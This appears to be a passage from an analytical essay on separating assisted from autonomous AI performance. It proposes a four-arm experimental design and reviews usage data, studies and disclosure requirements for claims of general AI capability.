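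Progress on messy work therefore seems to lag behind progress on clean work, and the dispute is about whether that lag is stable. Naam estimated that METR-style time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied, a gap of about five doublings. If time horizons on everyday research also double every 3.6 months, they will reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. If they double only every seven months, they will take almost three years, and by then the benchmark figures will be much further ahead.

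The two sides make different predictions. Cotra argues that if the acceleration in Anthropic's research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026. That would require AI to take over much of the remaining messy work in AI research, or to speed up the rest enough that it no longer holds progress back. Patel wrote in December 2025 that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make much of the current training on prepared tasks pointless, or they won't, and general AI is not imminent. Narayanan and Kapoor's position implies that benchmark scores will keep rising faster than reliability, and that economic effects will take longer than either. They argue that the gap between capability and reliability already helps explain why agents have had less economic impact than people expected.

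### Which claims human help counts against

If a system has the same information and tools as a professional, and someone still regularly has to redo its work, it can't replace the people in that job today. Epoch's results refute the claim that AI can replace them, at least for the tasks Epoch tested. The results don't refute the claim that fewer people could do the job, since one person might be able to correct the work of several agents.

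Needing a human somewhat weakens broader claims of general capability. A system whose work needs fixing on one kind of job may still outperform people on most others, so a single failure is little evidence that it falls short of OpenAI's definition of AGI or Mollick's. The evidence is much stronger if people have to do the same thing, such as judge whether a result suits its purpose, across many unrelated jobs. Such repeated failures also make it less likely that AI will soon do most work alone, though how much less depends on how fast that weakness is shrinking.

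Needing human help doesn't show that a model lacks broad knowledge or reasoning ability, and it gives no reason to doubt results that the model has achieved alone in other fields. It also doesn't show that a later model, or the same model with better memory and tools, will need the same help. Working without help doesn't show that a system is general either, since a chess program can win without human help but can't do anything else.

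## What measurements would separate assisted from autonomous performance?

To measure how much an AI system depends on people, an experimenter has to give the same tasks to people alone, the AI alone, and both together. Most studies, including METR's developer trials and UpBench, leave out at least one of these conditions. A complete experiment also includes a fourth condition, in which the AI gets a second attempt without help.

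### Four ways to do the same jobs

- In arm H, a professional does each job without AI.
- In arm A, the AI does each job with no human help between the brief and the result.
- In arm R, the AI also works alone, but it gets a second attempt if the judges reject its result. Nobody tells it what was wrong.
- In arm T, a professional does each job together with the AI.

All arms use the same jobs, briefs and judges, and the judges don't know which arm a result came from. A, R and T use the same AI model in the same scaffold. Different people have to do a given job in H and T, because someone who has already drawn a floor plan will find it easier the second time. The experimenter assigns them at random so that the best professionals don't all end up in one arm. If the professionals in H may ask the client questions, the experimenter should also run a version of A in which the AI may do the same,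 and report it separately.

If each letter stands for the number of jobs that the judges accept, then

- uplift = T − H
- human contribution = T − A
- human contribution beyond retrying = T − R

Here is an invented example with 100 floor-plan jobs and two AI systems:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| H: person alone | 80 | 80 |
| A: AI alone | 40 | 86 |
| R: AI alone with a second attempt | 52 | 89 |
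| T: person with AI | 88 | 88 |
| Uplift (T − H) | 8 | 8 |
| Human contribution (T − A) | 48 | 2 |
| Beyond retrying (T − R) | 36 | −1 |

The professional and the weaker AI together get 8 more jobs accepted than the professional alone and 48 more than the AI alone. A second attempt by the AI alone would have gained 12 of those 48, leaving 36 that retrying doesn't explain.

With the stronger AI, the uplift is still 8, but the human contribution is only 2. In the example, retrying fixes about a fifth of the failures in both cases, so the stronger AI gets 89 jobs accepted with a second attempt, one more than the pair.

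A study that measured only H and T would report the same uplift for both systems. But a firm that removed the professional would lose more than half of its accepted jobs with the weaker AI and almost none with the stronger one. Uplift studies alone therefore can't show whether the person is needed.

The human contribution can mislead as well. A professional who threw away all the weaker AI's drafts and worked by hand would still get 80 jobs accepted, for a human contribution of 40. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how the person and the AI may work together, such as whether the person can review the AI's output, redirect its approach, provide context or take over part of the task. If the person mostly reviews and the pair does better than the AI alone, human oversight still improves the work, but the same result isn't evidence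 about oversight if the two work on separate parts without interacting.

The retry arm also helps explain the failures. If the weaker AI had a 40% chance on every attempt at any job, a second attempt would raise its total from 40 to 64. If it always failed the same 60 jobs, the total would stay at 40. The example's 52 is halfway between, so some failures are bad luck and others are jobs the AI can't do. The AI gets a little human help in R, because it learns from the judges which jobs to retry. R therefore slightly overstates what the AI could do alone, so T − R is a cautious estimate of what the person adds. If the professional in T can send work back five times, the AI in R should also get five retries.

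A hundred jobs would be too few to measure small differences. If the arms are treated as separate samples, the uplift of 8 points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the AI might have made no difference. The human contribution of 48 points is clear, with a margin of about 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting the uplift, the experimenter would need about 325 jobs in each arm. Detecting a human contribution of two points would take more than 4,000. Comparing the arms job by job would reduce these numbers somewhat, but an experiment on ordinary professional work will usually be able to distinguish a large human contribution from a small one, but not a small one from zero.

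### What to record about each run

Two professionals in arm T can get the same plan accepted after very different amounts of work. One changes a date, and the other redraws half the walls. Five further measurements would tell them apart:

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Human minutes | Time spent prompting, watching, checking and repairing, with waiting counted separately |
| Interventions | How many there were, what kind, and why the person stepped in |
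| Acceptance without edits | Whether the judges accept the AI's output exactly as it delivered it |
| Repeated trials | How often the AI succeeds at the same job from a fresh start |
| Total cost | AI use, human time, failed attempts and checking |

Human minutes matter because someone can be responsible for work they barely look at. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to monitor. Only a record of employees' time could show how much of this output anyone had checked, since an organisation chart would show only who was in charge of it. Chan and colleagues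 propose time-tracking software for this, though they note it raises privacy concerns.

The kind of intervention matters more than the number. A client who changes the bathroom tiles ten times intervenes more often than an architect who moves one wall, but only the architect is correcting a mistake. An observer could sort interventions by the six roles described earlier, from setting the goal to approving. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list which actions their AI systems may take without human approval and which require different levels of it. An observer could use such a list to tell whether someone approved a step because they doubted the AI or because the company always requires approval.

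An experimenter can test whether a software agent needed a particular intervention by restoring the files and the agent's state to the moment before the person stepped in, then letting the agent continue alone. If it corrects the misplaced wall ten minutes later, the person saved time but wasn't needed to get the wall right. Several replays would be better than one, since the agent may act differently each time.

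Acceptance without edits is a blunt standard, like the "usable as delivered" scores in the MIT study. Measuring repair time as well shows whether the AI's near misses take a minute or an afternoon to fix.

Repeated trials show whether a system performs consistently. Zeinali and colleagues based their main results on one run per task but also collected four independent runs of each task to see how much repeated attempts mattered.

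The cost of an accepted job has to include the cost of finding it. Suppose an AI attempt costs $20 and 40% of the results are acceptable. Before review, each accepted job costs $50. If a professional paid $60 an hour spends half an hour reviewing each result, each attempt costs $50 and each accepted job costs $125. Zeinali and colleagues count the cost of every AI attempt, including those that fail or run out of time, and give no credit for a losing result even if part of it would have been useful.

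Some mistakes appear only after the judges have accepted the work. Chan and colleagues therefore propose rechecking AI-generated code and analyses later and counting the defects, grouped by how much human oversight each piece received. Companies could underestimate the benefit of review from these counts, because the code that staff review most closely may be the riskiest and may still contain more defects than code nobody read.

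### What experimenters have tried

Chan and colleagues want companies to compare people alone, AI alone and human-AI teams on AI research tasks. They consider this moderately feasible. Recruiting skilled researchers is expensive, but adding an AI-only arm costs very little if results for human experts already exist. But few of the comparisons in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis included an AI-only arm.

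A human-AI team's advantage over the AI alone varies with the skill of the people, so a report should state how skilled they were. The advantage also depends on the task. Long, ambiguous projects favour collaboration, while well-defined work that the AI can split into parallel parts favours letting it work alone, so a developer could get either result by choosing the tasks.

Companies also have reasons to withhold the results. As Chan and colleagues observe, a large advantage for human-AI teams could undermine the marketing of autonomous agents, and a large advantage for AI alone could alarm the public about unemployment or loss of control. This is a good reason for outsiders to run the comparison, or at least choose the tasks.

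Existing experiments include some of the arms but not all of them:

| | Person alone | AI alone | AI retries | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (proposal) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *CentaurEval* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Somerstep and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Simulated user |
| Zeinali and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Repeated runs | Yes |

*CentaurEval* (2025) is a set of coding problems designed to isolate what people and AI achieve by working together. In the session logs, the strongest participants reasoned through the problem with the AI and found better approaches that way. Of the 15 best performers, 12 reported relying on the AI strategically. This is evidence that collaboration can involve more than a person fixing an AI's mistakes. But the problems were designed to bring out the value of collaboration, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary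 programming needs it.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with and without a user to talk to. The researchers generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios across nine occupations, each with a key showing which software tools the agent should use and how. Working alone with full instructions, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, got about 60% of the required tool calls right and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow. In about 3,200 further runs, the request left out important details, and the agent could ask a simulated user for them. The simulated user also steered the agent.

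When working with the user, the agent completed more of the workflow but made more mistakes in its tool calls, and more of its statements lacked support in the tool results. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that people should keep checking the intermediate steps. They also suggest that AI may pose little risk of replacing whole occupations, because collaboration outperformed autonomous work.

The experiment is weak evidence for that, because no people took part. Kimi simulated the user and the tools as well as acting as the agent, so the collaboration was between copies of one model. The two conditions also differed in more than the user's presence. The requests contained less information, and a rating of how independently the agent finished replaced the workflow score. If one copy of a model can steer another towards a better result, a developer can build that steering into the scaffold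 without involving a person.

Zeinali and colleagues came closer to the four-arm design because they compared AI systems with real experts, both unaided and using AI. GLM 5.2's estimated net value per unit of energy was 70% lower when compared with assisted experts than with unaided ones, and the time it saved per unit of energy was 65% lower.

Part of that fall comes from calculating value as the expert's recorded time multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. A report that takes an unaided expert three hours at $40 an hour is worth $120. If an expert with AI takes 23% less time, the report is worth about $92, even if the client gets the same document. This is a sensible way to estimate how much labour an employer would save by automating the task, but it doesn't measure how good the AI's work is.

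The comparison also can't isolate the human contribution. The assisted experts may have used better models and tools than GLM 5.2, so beating it may reflect both their own work and the 'better AI. Running the same AI systems on the same tasks without the experts would separate the two.

### The case for testing people and AI together

Some researchers think testing AI alone encourages developers to build the wrong thing. In a 2025 paper, *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. According to Yi and colleagues, these evaluations are meant to measure how well AI augments people, how well people can understand it, and how well the two collaborate. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest randomised trials that vary inputs such as the model or the person's training to measure the value of each change.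 They also propose lasting public competitions for teams.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build on that proposal. They argue that benchmarks steer research, so ranking systems by how well they beat people encourages developers to replace workers. Such benchmarks also mostly reward confident answers, while a good colleague asks clarifying questions and admits uncertainty. *Position* cites Bansal and others, who found that improving an AI's accuracy when it works alone can make a human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

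Measurements of a human-AI team would cover its output as well as how much the person learns, how much mental effort the work takes, whether the person relies on the AI appropriately, and how well the two recover from misunderstandings. A test of AI alone can measure only the output.

Recruiting people is far slower than running a benchmark, so Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests for screening basic abilities, use simulated users while refining a system, and save real participants for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably show less bias, fatigue, emotion and variety than real ones, which is another reason to be cautious about the results from Kimi.

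Kulveit and colleagues may be right about what developers should build, but their argument doesn't establish what AI can already do alone. They mainly ask how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with an AI's help. This is a question about uplift, and the answer would be the same for the weaker and stronger systems in the floor-plan example. To test a claim about general capability, an experimenter also has to measure how the AI performs without the person.

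### What usage records can show

AI companies hold records of millions of real conversations, which cover far more kinds of work than any experiment. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into five types. Two of them count as automation:

- *Directive*: the user hands over a task, such as translating a document.
- *Feedback loop*: the user hands over a task and then asks for changes, such as making an email more casual.

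The other three count as augmentation:

- *Task iteration*: the user and Claude develop the work together.
- *Validation*: the user gets feedback on their own work.
- *Learning*: the user asks Claude to explain something.

According to Anthropic's January report, *Economic primitives* (2026), augmentation made up 56% of conversations on Claude.ai, the version for the general public, in January 2025. That share fell to 47% in August and had risen to 52% by November, when automation was at 45%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 53% for augmentation in February 2026.

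Companies that connect Claude to their own software delegate more of their work to it than Claude.ai users do. Anthropic's September 2025 report found automation patterns in 77% of this business use, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's March 2026 report, shows that the business figure later fell sharply.

These shares depend heavily on how augmentation and automation are defined. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classified 78.7% of 3,364 interaction patterns from Anthropic's data as augmentation, including feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of all the patterns. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, which would reduce the augmentation share to 46.2% and put most of the patterns under automation. Both classifications are defensible, because a user who asks for a more casual email has taken part in the work but may only have been stating a preference.

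Even with perfect definitions, a user's choice to collaborate wouldn't prove that the AI needed help. Some people collaborate because they want to learn. A request for Claude to explain compound interest counts as augmentation, even though Claude can write the explanation without help.

The product also influences how people work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that did so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude's freedom to make decisions averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Claude Code's more frequent use of stronger models doesn't fully explain the difference, since a gap of 0.26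 points remained when both products used Sonnet. The people may still have differed, and the figures don't show whether the blog posts were equally good. But so many Claude Code users would probably not stop at one prompt if a usable post required 13 rounds of help.

Habits also differ between people. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions and found that women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, after accounting for occupation. Only 12% of the sample were women, and women and men in the same occupation may do somewhat different tasks. Still, the gap suggests that people don't collaborate only where Claude would otherwise fail.

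Respondents who delegated more also thought AI could do more of their work. They may have learned this by watching it succeed, or they may have delegated because they already believed it. An experiment that randomly assigned people to delegate could separate these explanations, which usage records can't do.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, may have encouraged the return to collaboration in November 2025. Coding work has also been moving from Claude.ai to automated workflows elsewhere. When people move tasks they can delegate out of Claude.ai, a larger share of the remaining conversations is collaborative, even if Claude needs no more help than before.

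The best evidence in these records that collaboration helps comes from experienced users. According to PPC Land, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand Claude a complete task. Their conversations succeeded 73.1% of the time, compared with 66.7% for newer users. The difference in success rates shrank to about four points after Anthropic accounted for the task, model, country and purpose. Experienced users may get better results because they collaborate more.

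But people who found Claude unhelpful may have left within six months, and early users may have been more skilled to begin with. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. Above all, nobody reran the same tasks without the user, so the records contain nothing like arm A. Anthropic could add that arm for a sample of collaborative conversations by giving Claude the original request, along with any facts and preferences the user mentioned later, and having independent judges compare the result with what the user ended up with.

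Delegation doesn't prove success, either. Someone might ask Claude for a report, copy it into a document and spend an hour correcting it. The record would show a single instruction and count as automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that users choose tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and solve parts of the problem themselves. The length of the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions therefore measures what people and AI achieve together, and isn't comparable with METR's time horizons, which measure the AI alone.

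Despite these faults, the distinction between automation and augmentation seems relevant to employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combines Anthropic's automation and augmentation shares with payroll records from 25,000 US firms, covering 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has since fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where more Claude use was automation. The augmentation share had no clear relationship with employment.

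This result suggests that automation and augmentation are more than labels for different styles of chatting. It fits the idea that employers hire fewer beginners when AI can take over whole tasks. But it is a correlation across occupations, and many other things have changed in those occupations since 2022. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years it covers. The Lab cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring, and a Danish study in which changes at firms were unrelated to whether they encouraged AI use.

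Evidence that AI caused firms to hire fewer junior programmers would not show that AI works without people. A firm could hire fewer of them because one senior programmer can now check the work of several agents.

### What a general-capability claim should disclose

Anyone who claims that an AI system can do most of the work people do, or that it can't, should disclose:

1. **The definition.** What counts as general capability, what share of tasks the system must pass, and whether a task is one step or a whole job.
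2. **The jobs.** Who chose them, how, and what kinds of work they left out.
3. **The preparation.** The brief, files, examples and expert instructions that people supplied before the system started.
4. **The system.** The model, scaffold, tools, time limit and computing budget, with the number of attempts and how someone or something chose the final result.
5. **The human help.** Minutes spent, the number and kind of interventions, and which of them a law or company rule required.
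6. **The standard.** Who judged the work, whether they knew where it came from, and whether they accepted it without edits.
7. **The comparison.** Results for people alone, AI alone, AI with another attempt, and people with AI, including margins of error and the skill of the people.
8. **The reliability and cost.** Success on repeated trials, and the full cost of an accepted job, including failures and checking.
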